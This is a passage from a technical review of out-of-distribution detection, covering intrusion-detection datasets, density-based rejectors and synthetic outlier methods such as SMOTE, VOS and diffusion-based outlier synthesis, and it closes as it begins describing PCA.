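The dataset also has known faults. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined it in detail in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, and Matejek and colleagues attribute some of the problems to bugs in CICFlowMeter. In one fault, called a TCP appendix, the leftover packets at the end of a connection get their own flow record. In another, flows are labelled as attacks even though the attempts never delivered their harmful content. Both faults can add rows to an attack class that look just like benign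 rows, so some of the overlap in this dataset may be artificial. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) reviews errors in both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor.

A classifier could also recognise attacks in this dataset from quirks of the simulated network, without learning anything that applies elsewhere. The attacking computers have fixed addresses, and Matejek and colleagues found only two attack packets that used UDP. According to FKIE-CAD's *CIC IDS2017* page, the release includes the original packet captures, so researchers can rebuild the flow table to fix some of these faults.

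### Unseen attacks on the same network

Xu and Liu compared two supervised neural networks with two detectors trained only on benign flows, local outlier factor (LOF) and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The SVM draws a boundary around most of its training flows. They withheld slowloris, Slowhttptest and Bot attacks from training, then tested on all 13,261 flows from those attacks and an equal number of benign flows.

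| Model | Unseen attacks detected | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 17.5% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| One-class SVM | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| LOF | 38.0% | 16.3% |

These figures come from the published counts of correct and incorrect classifications. In their summary, Xu and Liu report that LOF had a recall of 83.7% on unseen attacks, but 83.7% is the share of benign flows it classified correctly.

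The one-class SVM did best on the withheld attacks but missed almost all of some other attacks. It had trained only on benign traffic, so SSH password guessing and port scans were also new to it, yet it detected only 0.1% of the former and 1% of the latter. LOF, using the same columns, detected 99% of the SSH attacks while flagging about 17% of benign flows. If the SSH attacks had been indistinguishable from benign traffic, LOF would have flagged only about 17% of them. The SVM therefore missed them mainly because of its boundary rather than overlap with benign traffic.

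Corsini and Yang found a similar contrast between detectors. They trained a network on benign traffic and three attacks from the 2018 dataset, then tested it on the other attacks. The network compressed 20 columns into two features, and six detectors used either these features or the network's outputs. One detector, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the outputs vary. Another, the silhouette score, compares an input's distances to the class centres. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of validation traffic from the known classes.

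The table gives the percentage of unseen attack flows rejected for three choices of training attacks. The second figure in each cell is for training with centre loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a common point.

| Detector | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 33.9 / 53.2 | 65.1 / 65.1 | 61.3 / 66.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 48.1 / 57.3 | 65.1 / 66.4 | 67.2 / 59.9 |
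| ODIN | 20.6 / 61.6 | 51.4 / 57.2 | 58.3 / 46.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.7 / 48.5 | 32.3 / 65.1 | 33.4 / 45.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.9 / 74.2 | 59.5 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 56.7 |
| Silhouette | 9.5 / 33.8 | 25.4 / 56.6 | 17.9 / 39.4 |

A covariance matrix for two features has only three distinct entries, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the poor Mahalanobis results. Overlap cannot explain all of them either. For the first choice of training attacks, without centre loss, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 0.1% of botnet flows, while nearest-neighbour distance rejected 97% using the same two features. A likely reason is that the classes are not Gaussian, which would also explain why centre loss helped the Mahalanobis detector each time. Corsini and Yang instead blame the small changes that this version of the detector makes to each input, which may not suit flow columns. Their experiment does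 not distinguish between the two explanations.

In the same test, however, nearest-neighbour distance rejected only 1% of one slow denial-of-service attack, while the Mahalanobis detector caught all of it. Combining all six detectors, each with and without centre loss, caught 93% to 99% of unseen attacks across both datasets, but raised the false-alarm rate on benign traffic from 5% to as much as 36%.

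The labels used in training also mattered. In training without centre loss, the share rejected by nearest-neighbour distance fell by 9 to 12 percentage points when Corsini and Yang merged the three training attacks into one "malicious" class. With a single attack class, training does less to make the network distinguish between types of attack.

All these results, including the averages, leave out one of the hardest cases, infiltration attacks, which neither the classifier nor the detectors handled well. Corsini and Yang used these attacks to tune ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector instead.

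### Traffic from another network

The combined detectors trained on the 2018 data rejected unseen attacks much more often when the attacks came from another network, but mostly because they were detecting the change of network. They rejected almost every attack in CICIDS2017, including types that had been in the training data, and more than 70% of its benign traffic. The higher detection rate is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise new attacks.

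A classifier without a detector accepts traffic from a new network and misclassifies it. Matejek and colleagues trained classifiers on UNSW-NB15, from 2015, and tested them on CICIDS2017. The classifiers labelled about 82% of benign packets as attacks. Much more web traffic was encrypted by 2017 than in 2015, which may explain part of this error.

### Densities fitted to learned features

SAFE-NID classifies single packets, so it can respond before a connection ends. A transformer, a type of neural network common in language models, reads up to 1,500 bytes of a packet's content and a few header fields, then labels the packet benign or malicious. The safeguard fits one probability density to the transformer's features for benign packets and another to its features for malicious packets. It then scores each new packet under the density for the class the transformer predicted.

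Matejek and colleagues withheld one attack at a time from training. A convolutional network still classified 94% of web password-guessing packets and 75% of DoS Hulk packets as malicious, probably because it had been trained on similar attacks. But it classified as malicious only 0.3% of FTP password-guessing packets, 0.3% of SSH password-guessing packets and 7.8% of infiltration packets. The researchers evaluated the safeguard on these last three attacks. The table gives the safeguard's AUROC with the transformer and the share of unseen attack packets it rejected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

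| Withheld attack | Highest class probability | Gaussian | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 0.403 / 0.2% | 0.995 / 100% | 0.994 / 100% |
| SSH password guessing | 0.192 / 0.2% | 0.982 / 94.9% | 0.990 / 100% |
| Infiltration | 0.317 / 3.4% | 0.955 / 71.3% | 0.967 / 77.9% |

The transformer was usually more confident about unseen attacks than about known traffic, so its highest class probability was worse than chance at detecting them. The two densities worked far better, and the Gaussian nearly matched the normalising flow. The features mattered more than the choice of density. With a convolutional network's features, the Gaussian's AUROC for SSH password guessing was only 0.725. These results somewhat overstate performance because each one uses the best-performing network layer.

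The rarity of unseen attacks also lowers precision. The test had between 646 and 1,954 known packets for every unseen attack packet, so at a 5% false-alarm rate only about 1% to 3% of the normalising flow's alarms would be correct.

Latent Sculpting applies a similar idea to flow records. It trains a transformer to pull benign flows into a compact ball and push known attacks outside it, then fits a normalising flow to the benign features. The system flags any record that falls outside the ball, and any record inside it whose density is below a threshold. The threshold is set to reject 15% of benign validation flows.

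Thapa Chhetri and colleagues withheld the Bot, slowloris, Slowhttptest and infiltration attacks. The first stage alone detected almost no Bot or infiltration flows, so separating known attacks from benign traffic did not separate these two new ones. Adding the density raised average detection to 49% for Bot and 79% for infiltration. Overall, the full system detected 90% of unseen attacks, with an AUROC of 0.913.

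However, it also flagged about 18% of benign flows. The test set held equal numbers of benign and attack flows, so the reported precision of 83% is much higher than it would be in use. If one flow in 100 were an attack, precision would be about 5%. The infiltration result is also unreliable, since the class has only 36 flows. Three training runs with different random seeds detected 16, 34 and 35 of them.

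Thapa Chhetri and colleagues compare their 79% for infiltration with 7.8% for Matejek and colleagues' SAFE-NID, but the lower figure is for the SAFE-NID classifier without its safeguard. With the safeguard, SAFE-NID rejected 78% of infiltration packets at a much lower false-alarm rate. The 79% and 78% are only roughly comparable, because the first is measured on flows and the second on packets.

### A detector designed for unbalanced attacks

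*RPM-NET* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed for attack classes of very different sizes. For each known class, the detector learns a "reciprocal point" that represents what the class is not. Training moves the inputs of each class away from that class's point, up to a limit. Known classes should end up around the edge of the feature space, leaving the centre for unknown inputs. The detector rejects an input if it is close to every reciprocal point.

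On CICIDS2017, RPM-Net and an earlier method, EVM, both had an AUROC of 0.960, but RPM-Net had an AUPR of 0.652 for flagging unknown attacks, compared with 0.297 for EVM. RPM-Net therefore had far fewer known flows among its highest anomaly scores, which matters more than the tie in AUROC when attacks are rare. Adding a term that makes classes more compact and separates them raised RPM-Net's AUROC to 0.974 and its AUPR to 0.671.

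These results do not show that RPM-Net solves the problem of rare classes. Its five known classes were the four largest in the dataset and FTP password guessing, which has nearly 8,000 flows. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also did not compare balanced and unbalanced versions of the training data, so the gain may be unrelated to imbalance.

### Attacks that resemble normal traffic

*When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about overlap. Alalawi trained an XGBoost classifier to separate attacks from benign traffic in UNSW-NB15, leaving out one attack family at a time, then used random forests to measure how easily each family could be told apart from the other attacks and from benign traffic.

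| Withheld family | Detected when in training | Detected when withheld | AUROC against other attacks | AUROC against benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 99% | 98% | 0.93 | 0.998 |
| Fuzzers | 90% | 40% | 0.98 | 0.942 |
| Denial of service | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Backdoor | 100% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Shellcode | 99% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.998 |
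| Worms | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Only Fuzzers, which send malformed data to a program to find weaknesses, became much harder to detect. Shellcode and worms were slightly more distinct from the other attacks, but the classifier still caught almost all of them. Fuzzers differ because they are the hardest family to separate from benign traffic. Their AUROC was 0.942, meaning the random forest ranked about 6% of Fuzzer–benign pairs wrongly, compared with at most 0.2% for the other families.

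The classifier most needs help with Fuzzers, but density-based rejection is likely to struggle with them because they resemble known traffic. Alalawi treats the result as an association, not proof of a cause, which is reasonable because the classifier failed on only one family. Fuzzers were also the hardest family to detect when the training data included them.

The same study found that what changes between the training and test data matters more than how easy the change is to detect. A random forest could distinguish the training data from the official test data in both UNSW-NB15 (AUROC 0.81) and an older dataset, NSL-KDD (AUROC 0.87), but only NSL-KDD's test data contained new types of attack. The three classifiers' average gaps between confidence and accuracy rose from less than 1 percentage point to between 17 and 21 on NSL-KDD, but stayed below 7 on UNSW-NB15.

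### Comparing detectors at fixed rejection rates

The best detector can also depend on how much traffic an operator is willing to reject. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) compared ODIN with GradBP, which rejects inputs that would change the network a lot if it were trained on them. Their classifiers used the size and direction of 100 packets from each connection instead of a flow record. One classifier separated malware from benign traffic, and the other identified eight kinds of application traffic. Each table cell gives the share of unknown inputs rejected, followed by the false-alarm rate.

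| Task | Share of all inputs rejected | ODIN | GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10% | 31% / 3% | 30% / 3% |
| Malware | 30% | 66% / 18% | 82% / 12% |
| Malware | 50% | 75% / 41% | 98% / 33% |
| Applications | 10% | 21% / 7% | 20% / 7% |
| Applications | 30% | 70% / 20% | 59% / 22% |
| Applications | 50% | 92% / 39% | 84% / 41% |

The detectors performed almost identically at a 10% rejection rate, but at higher rates GradBP was better for malware and ODIN was better for applications. A comparison at one threshold could therefore favour either method.

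The rejection rate also depends on the mix of inputs. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the inputs in the malware test were unknown, so a detector that rejected 10% of all inputs could catch at most 40% of the unknown ones.

### Dimension, overlap or imbalance

Having too few rows for the number of columns is a serious problem only for the smallest classes in CICIDS2017. With 71 columns, infiltration, SQL injection and Heartbleed have too few flows for an invertible covariance matrix. Cross-site scripting has 652 flows, enough for the factor √(1 − d/n) to be 0.94 under the Gaussian model, and for benign traffic the factor is almost exactly 1. Duplicate columns can make the matrix singular for a class of any size, which can be fixed by removing columns but not by adding data. Irrelevant columns may also hide unusual values in useful ones, but none of these experiments varied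 only the number of columns.

Overlap is the best explanation for the failure on Fuzzers. It probably also makes infiltration harder to detect, but CICIDS2017 has too few infiltration flows to measure detection precisely. The dataset's labelling faults may add to the overlap. The packet results suggest that the choice of data also matters. SAFE-NID detected most infiltration packets without training on any, possibly because its input included their content, which flow records leave out.

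Imbalance clearly reduces precision when attacks are rare, but its effect on what a model learns is harder to isolate. Xu and Liu's multilayer perceptron detected only 14% of web password guessing and 3% of cross-site scripting, even though its training data included both. The first stage of Latent Sculpting detected 93% and 96% of these attacks, respectively, after training on far fewer benign flows. This suggests the attacks are separable and that the large benign class overwhelmed them in Xu and Liu's training. But the two systems also differed in their networks, columns and training objectives.

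Rarity alone does not make an attack hard to detect. Worms are the rarest family in UNSW-NB15, yet Alalawi's classifier caught practically all of them without training on any. A cleaner test would be to reduce a common attack, such as DoS Hulk, to 36 training flows and leave everything else unchanged. A large drop in detection would then be due to the lack of examples, because the attack would resemble benign traffic as much as before.

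## Generating new samples

Developers generate artificial samples either to add examples of a rare known class or to provide outliers for training the detector. Samples for a rare class should lie inside that class and carry its label, while outliers should lie outside every known class. An outlier placed inside a known class trains the detector to reject good inputs, and a rare-class sample placed outside its class trains it to accept unknown ones.

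### Interpolating within a rare class

The standard way to enlarge a rare class is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in 2002 in the paper *SMOTE*. It takes a sample xᵢ of the rare class, picks one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ in the same class (usually from the nearest five), and places a new sample x* at a random point on the line between them:

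x* = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one flow from a rare attack has 10 packets in 1 second and another has 20 packets in 4 seconds. With λ = 0.4, SMOTE creates a flow with 14 packets in 2.2 seconds.

More than 34,000 works cite SMOTE (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*). But its inventors designed it for classifiers, and it is much less useful for estimating a class density.

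SMOTE cannot make a singular covariance matrix invertible, because each new sample lies on a line between two existing ones and so adds no new direction. CICIDS2017 has only 36 infiltration flows, so their covariance matrix over 71 columns would stay singular however many samples SMOTE added.

The new samples also vary too little. If xᵢ and xⱼ were independent draws from a class with covariance Σ, the interpolated samples would have covariance (2/3)Σ, because (1 − λ)² + λ² averages 2/3. Neighbours are usually closer together than independent draws, which weakens the effect, but the difference is small in high dimensions. For a Gaussian class with 2,000 features, a density fitted to interpolated samples would give new real inputs an average squared distance of about 3,000 instead of 2,000. A threshold meant to accept 95% of the class would be about 2,105, so it would reject nearly all real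 inputs from that class. Setting the threshold on real held-out inputs would fix this, but a rare class has few inputs to hold out.

Intharah and colleagues also cite a proof that the density of SMOTE samples vanishes near the edge of the region a class occupies. Extra samples would help most there, because a rejector has to draw its threshold near that edge.

Classifiers also have trouble with high-dimensional data. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, found that SMOTE usually helped when there were few variables. With many variables, it did not reduce most classifiers' bias towards the common class, and discarding some common-class samples worked better. SMOTE did help nearest-neighbour classifiers, but only after most of the variables were removed. Published successes provide little evidence about high-dimensional data, because half of the dataset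 entries that Intharah and colleagues audited had nine or fewer features.

Even when the data have few dimensions, much of the apparent benefit of generating samples comes from moving the decision threshold. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE did better than no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean, which combines the accuracies on the two classes at one threshold, but in only 49.7% by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without new samples gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04.

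### What SMOTE does to calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Training on artificially balanced classes makes it poorly calibrated, because it learns the wrong class frequencies. Suppose a rare class makes up 1% of inputs, and a developer adds samples until it makes up half of the training set. An input that is four times as likely under the rare class as under the common one then gets a probability of 80% for the rare class. The true probability is about 4%, so a monitor that accepts answers with at least 80% confidence would accept an answer that is wrong about 96% of the time.

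Studies of medical risk models show this error. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) recounts simulations in which SMOTE and simpler forms of resampling made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome. In Intharah and colleagues' benchmark, SMOTE worsened the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) in 470 of 636 comparisons.

The damage may be small for some classifiers. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets. SMOTE increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by only 0.009, and its gains in telling the classes apart usually outweighed that increase. Discarding common-class samples was far worse, raising the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with an imbalance ratio of 70. Refitting the probabilities on separate data repaired the damage in Liu's tests, although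 Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which this did not always work.

If resampling changes only the class frequencies, a simple formula can undo its effect. In the example above, dividing the odds by 99 turns 80% back into 4%. Liu found that this formula corrected the models trained on fewer common-class samples but not those trained with SMOTE, because SMOTE also distorts the class-conditional density. This finding matters especially for density-based rejectors, which rely on that density.

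### Samples that land in another class

SMOTE uses only samples from the rare class, so it can place new ones inside a neighbouring class. Suppose a rare class of delivery vehicles includes one 3 metres long and one 6 metres long. SMOTE could generate a sample at their midpoint, 4.5 metres, which is the length of an average car. A density fitted to such samples would also cover the lengths between the two kinds of delivery vehicle, so the detector would accept any unknown vehicle in that range.

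*Stop Oversampling for Class Imbalance Learning* (2022) tests for this error by hiding some common-class samples, generating rare-class samples with several methods, and checking whether the new samples match the hidden ones. It concludes that developers should avoid oversampling altogether. That goes too far, because where classes overlap, a point close to a hidden common-class sample may still plausibly belong to the rare class. The risk of this error is probably greatest when a class has very few, scattered examples, which is also when developers are most tempted to use SMOTE.

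Resampling the whole dataset before splitting it inflates the results, because training samples can then be interpolations of test samples. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications do this. SMOTE also cannot supply the held-out inputs that conformal calibration needs, because interpolated samples follow a different distribution from real ones.

### Boundary samples from a generative adversarial network

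Artificial outliers can replace the auxiliary images that outlier exposure needs. Suitable images can be difficult to collect, so researchers have tried to make outliers from the known data alone.

The four researchers who introduced the Mahalanobis detector for neural networks had already proposed one way to do this in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017). They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing networks. The generator G turns random noise into images, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the combined objective:

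min_G max_D min_θ E_known[−log P_θ(y|x)] + β E_G[KL(U‖P_θ(y|x))] + E_known[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here P_θ(y|x) is the classifier's probability for class y, U gives every class the same probability, and β is a weight. The terms have different jobs:

- The classification term trains the classifier on known images.
- The KL term is small when the classifier is unsure about generated images. Both the classifier and the generator try to reduce it.
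- The two terms with D form an ordinary GAN, which pushes the generator towards realistic images.

The generator therefore has to make images that look real but that the classifier labels with low confidence. Such images should lie at the edge of the known data. In a test with two Gaussian clusters, an ordinary GAN produced points in the dense centres, while the modified GAN produced points around the edges.

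The method assumes that a classifier trained to be uncertain at the edge of the known data will also be uncertain farther away. It also needs generated outliers on every side of that data, but *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) found in simple low-dimensional tests that the generator covered only part of the boundary. A detector trained on these samples can remain confident in the areas they miss.

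GANs are also hard to train on images. In later tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data, the GAN method had an AUROC of 0.896 with one type of network but only 0.541 with another. The energy score, which needs no outliers, had 0.919 and 0.945. It is computed from the raw class scores fₖ(x) that a network produces before turning them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log ∑ₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Low energy means that at least one class has a high score, so the detector rejects inputs with high energy.

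### Virtual outlier synthesis

Those tests come from Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, who avoid generating images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) creates feature vectors instead, which have far fewer dimensions than images. It repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Store the features of the latest 1,000 training samples of each class.
2. Compute each class's mean and one covariance matrix shared by all classes.
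3. Draw 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep only the one with the lowest density as a virtual outlier v.
4. Pass v through the network's last layer to get class scores, and compute its energy.
5. Update the network so that it classifies known samples correctly and separates their energies from those of the virtual outliers.

A small extra network φ turns the energy into an estimated probability of being an outlier, u(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ(E(x)))). The full training loss is:

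L = L_task + β(E_outlier[−log u(v)] + E_known[−log(1 − u(x))])

L_task is the ordinary training loss, and β weights the outlier terms. After training, u(x) is the anomaly score. Du and colleagues also let the network learn a separate weight for each class in the energy, to allow for unequal class sizes. With photographs of 20 kinds of object as the known data, these learned weights reduced FPR95 from 51.6% to 47.5%.

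The virtual outliers lie close to the known data. For a Gaussian class with 512 features, a typical sample has a squared distance of 512 from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples has about 640, so that outlier is only about 12% farther from the mean than a typical known input. This gives the network a tight boundary to learn, but only on the outer side of each class. The virtual outliers do not resemble unknown inputs that lie closer to a class mean than most known inputs do, like the tractor among the cars.

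Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detectors, networks that find and label objects in photographs. When the known data were the 20 kinds of object and the unknown data were other photographs from the MS-COCO collection, VOS had an AUROC of 0.887 and an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 0.837 and 56.9% for the energy score without synthesis. On street scenes, VOS reduced FPR95 from 60.1% to 44.3%.

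Having outliers may matter more than their exact shape. When Du and colleagues replaced the virtual outliers with plain Gaussian noise, the AUROC on the 20-object task was 0.860, which still achieved nearly half of the virtual outliers' gain over the energy score. But adding noise to the features of known objects was harmful and gave an AUROC of only 0.680, presumably because many of the altered features still looked like known objects.

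### Methods that avoid the class Gaussians

VOS models the features as the Mahalanobis detector does, with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix, and draws its outliers from these Gaussians. If the features are not Gaussian, a sample with low density under this model could lie in the middle of the real data or far outside it.

VOS may tolerate such errors better than the Mahalanobis detector because it needs only useful training examples, not an accurate density for every input. On the 20-object task, VOS had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.593 for the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary detector. Still, several groups have tried to remove the assumption.

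Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, trained networks with two or three features so that they could plot the features. Each class formed a narrow streak, very unlike a Gaussian, though this does not show what happens with hundreds of features. Their method draws easy outliers uniformly from a box around the known features. For harder outliers, it trains a GAN to imitate known features, then moves the generated features towards the edge of the known data. A separate network learns to distinguish both kinds of outlier from real features, and the classifier does not change.

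NPOS, a successor to VOS, finds the training samples farthest from their nearest neighbours, treats them as the boundary, adds random noise to them and keeps the results farthest from the known data. HamOS, described in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also uses neighbour distances. It moves step by step through the feature space with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing varied samples from a complicated distribution.

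Other recent methods use Stable Diffusion, a large diffusion model that generates images from text. The model represents a text prompt as a list of numbers, so changing those numbers slightly can produce an image just outside a known class. Dream-OOD does this but still fits a round Gaussian to each class. In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) choose the changes by nearest-neighbour distance instead. Their method, OAL, trains on Stable Diffusion's compressed representations without turning them into images.

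*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) introduces NCIS, which only partly avoids the assumption that each class is Gaussian. NCIS finds the prompt embedding that best reproduces each training image, then trains an invertible network to map these embeddings into a simpler space. It fits a Gaussian to each class there, draws samples from low-density regions, and maps them back to generate images. The classes can therefore have curved shapes in the original space, but they must still be roughly Gaussian in the new one.

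The table compares these methods with the energy score, which uses no synthetic outliers. Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95. Both are averaged over several collections of unknown images, except in the first two rows, which use only MS-COCO.

| Study | Known data | Energy score | VOS | NPOS | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 20 kinds of object | 0.837 / 56.9% | 0.887 / 47.5% | – | – |
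| Du and colleagues | Street scenes | 0.775 / 60.1% | 0.869 / 44.3% | – | – |
| Du and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.919 / 33.0% | 0.941 / 24.9% | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.937 / 23.2% | 0.938 / 22.2% | 0.609 / 80.7% | 0.952 / 17.9% (OAL) |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.809 / 55.8% | 0.786 / 60.3% | 0.522 / 91.8% | 0.834 / 51.3% (OAL) |
| Doorenbos and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.771 / 80.2% | 0.795 / 74.0% | 0.859 / 46.7% | 0.975 / 10.8% (NCIS) |
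| Doorenbos and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | 0.895 / 48.7% | 0.900 / 49.0% | 0.890 / 44.0% | 0.933 / 33.9% (NCIS) |

VOS clearly improved detection in its inventors' tests but helped much less in other groups' tests, and Gao and colleagues found it worse than no synthesis on CIFAR-100. Results for NPOS conflict even more. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data, its FPR95 was 11% in one study and 89% in the other. Differences in training evidently matter as much as the method. OAL's gain on CIFAR-100 is also modest, since the plain nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.837 in the same tests without using any outliers.

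Much of NCIS's strong result on CIFAR-100 comes from how the researchers shrank the generated images before training. In a version that used Dream-OOD's image representation and NPOS's sampling, switching to a smoother shrinking method reduced FPR95 from 48.8% to 33.5%. Mixing two shrinking methods later reduced it from 18.6% to 12.8%. Replacing a simpler linear model with the invertible network contributed only 1.6 percentage points. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond more to fine image statistics than to what an image shows. If so, a detector can learn to recognise traces of the generation process, which images of real unknown objects will not have.

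Diffusion methods also rely on outside knowledge that Stable Diffusion learned from a vast collection of images, which makes them harder to apply to unusual data. Doorenbos and colleagues note that the model's image decoder limits how realistic outliers can be in fields such as medical imaging.

### How many real outliers are enough

Real images don't contain the traces a generator leaves, and only a few may be needed. When Du and colleagues trained their object detector on real outliers instead of virtual ones, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902.

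In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied how many real outliers a detector needs. They treated one class at a time as normal and the other classes as anomalies, then trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal class from random images that included none of the anomaly classes. On 30 ImageNet classes, the classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.916 for the best earlier method that used no outliers. About 256 random images were enough to beat that method.

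This is surprising because 256 images cover only a tiny fraction of what might appear. One likely explanation is that the network only has to learn what distinguishes a dragonfly, for example, from ordinary photographs, and a small varied sample is enough to show that. A single outlier gave an AUROC of up to 0.793, but the researchers found it by searching for the image with the best test result, which a developer could not do. With the worst single image, the ordinary classifier's AUROC was 0.263, far below chance.

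More outliers were necessary when the normal data were diverse. Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task by treating all classes but one as normal and the remaining class as the anomaly. No single set of features then describes the normal data, so the network has to learn a boundary around many separate groups. This is much closer to a classifier with many known classes, so most safety monitors will probably need more than 256 outliers.

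Random images also helped little when the anomalies were subtle, because they don't show a network what those anomalies look like. MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured objects such as screws, and the anomalies are scratches and other defects. Even with a huge collection of random photographs as outliers, the methods reached an AUROC of only about 0.70, compared with about 0.99 for the best specialised method.

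These results are mixed evidence for using outliers close to the boundary. With only one outlier, images with colours similar to the normal class were more often among the worst choices. Doorenbos and colleagues used thousands of synthetic outliers and found that closer ones worked better until they became too similar to the training data. Many close outliers are probably needed because each one covers only a small part of the boundary.

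### The objection to outlier exposure

Li and colleagues argue that outlier exposure does not solve the underlying problem and can make a classifier less robust. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without, then tested both on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of unfamiliar images, including some it could otherwise have classified correctly. Accuracy on ordinary images of the known classes also fell.

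They also object that training on one set of outliers may not help a network detect others. Outlier exposure did not improve the detection of handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class of unknown objects, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third. The network classed bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as unknown, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

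Outlier exposure still improved detection on most of the sets of new classes that Li and colleagues tested, and detecting new classes is a rejector's main purpose. A developer can also avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a separate rejector on the outliers, as Pei and colleagues did with synthetic features. However, the rejector may withhold too many of the classifier's answers.

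This reply does not address the objection about unfamiliar kinds of outlier, because training on outliers helps a detector most with inputs that resemble them. Latent Sculpting had the same problem with network data, where pushing known attacks away from benign traffic did little to help it detect the unseen Bot attack.

### Why tables are harder

A changed row in a table is much harder to judge than a changed image. A slightly blurred or recoloured photograph still recognisably shows the same thing, and anyone can check a generated image by looking at it. A changed row may stay in its own class or move into another, which is why Zoppi and colleagues avoided random noise. It may also describe something that could never happen.

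All three outcomes are possible for the short website visit described earlier, which had 12 outgoing and 20 incoming packets in 1.6 seconds (20 packets per second) on port 443.

| Change | What the new row describes | What a detector learns if the row is labelled an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Duration becomes 1.7 seconds, with the rates recalculated | Another normal website visit | To reject normal traffic |
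| Port becomes 22, which SSH logins use | Possibly a normal login or a known password-guessing attack | To reject a known class |
| Incoming packets become 40, with the rates unchanged | Nothing possible, because 52 packets in 1.6 seconds is 32.5 per second | To check the arithmetic |

The impossible row is the most misleading. A detector could separate such rows from real ones almost perfectly using only the inconsistencies between their columns. Real attacks never have these inconsistencies, because the same program calculates the columns for every flow. The detector would therefore do very well on synthetic outliers but learn nothing about new attacks, much as image detectors can learn to rely on traces of resizing.

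SMOTE can create impossible rows too. In the example at the start, the two attack flows have rates of 10 and 5 packets per second. With λ = 0.4, SMOTE gives the new flow 14 packets, a duration of 2.2 seconds and a rate of 8 packets per second, but 14 packets in 2.2 seconds is 6.4 per second. The rate is wrong because interpolation does not preserve ratios, although it does preserve sums, so the total rate would still equal the outgoing rate plus the incoming rate. Interpolation can also produce fractions of a packet, or port 51 as the midpoint between ports 22 and 80. The original SMOTE paper includes a version for tables that mix numbers and categories, which avoids averaging ports if the developer marks them as categories. Recalculating the derived columns after interpolation fixes the rates. Even with both steps, the new flow may not be a realistic example of the attack.

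Creating outliers among a network's features, as VOS does, avoids adding impossible rows to the table. However, some of these feature vectors may not correspond to any possible row. The tests of VOS, NPOS, OAL and NCIS described above also all used images.

Holding out whole classes gives valid unknown rows for testing. For training, developers could use real attacks recorded on other networks as outliers, but those rows differ from the known data in more than the attack. A rejector trained on them might respond to the change of network instead, as Corsini and Yang's detectors did. A safer option is to run new kinds of traffic on the same network and compute the columns with the same program. This takes more work, but it produces only rows that can occur, with known labels.

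## Reducing the number of dimensions

A developer who cannot get more samples can instead give the detector fewer dimensions to estimate. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most:

1. Subtract the mean μ from every training input and compute the covariance matrix.
2. Find the matrix's eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. Sort the directions from highest variance to lowest.
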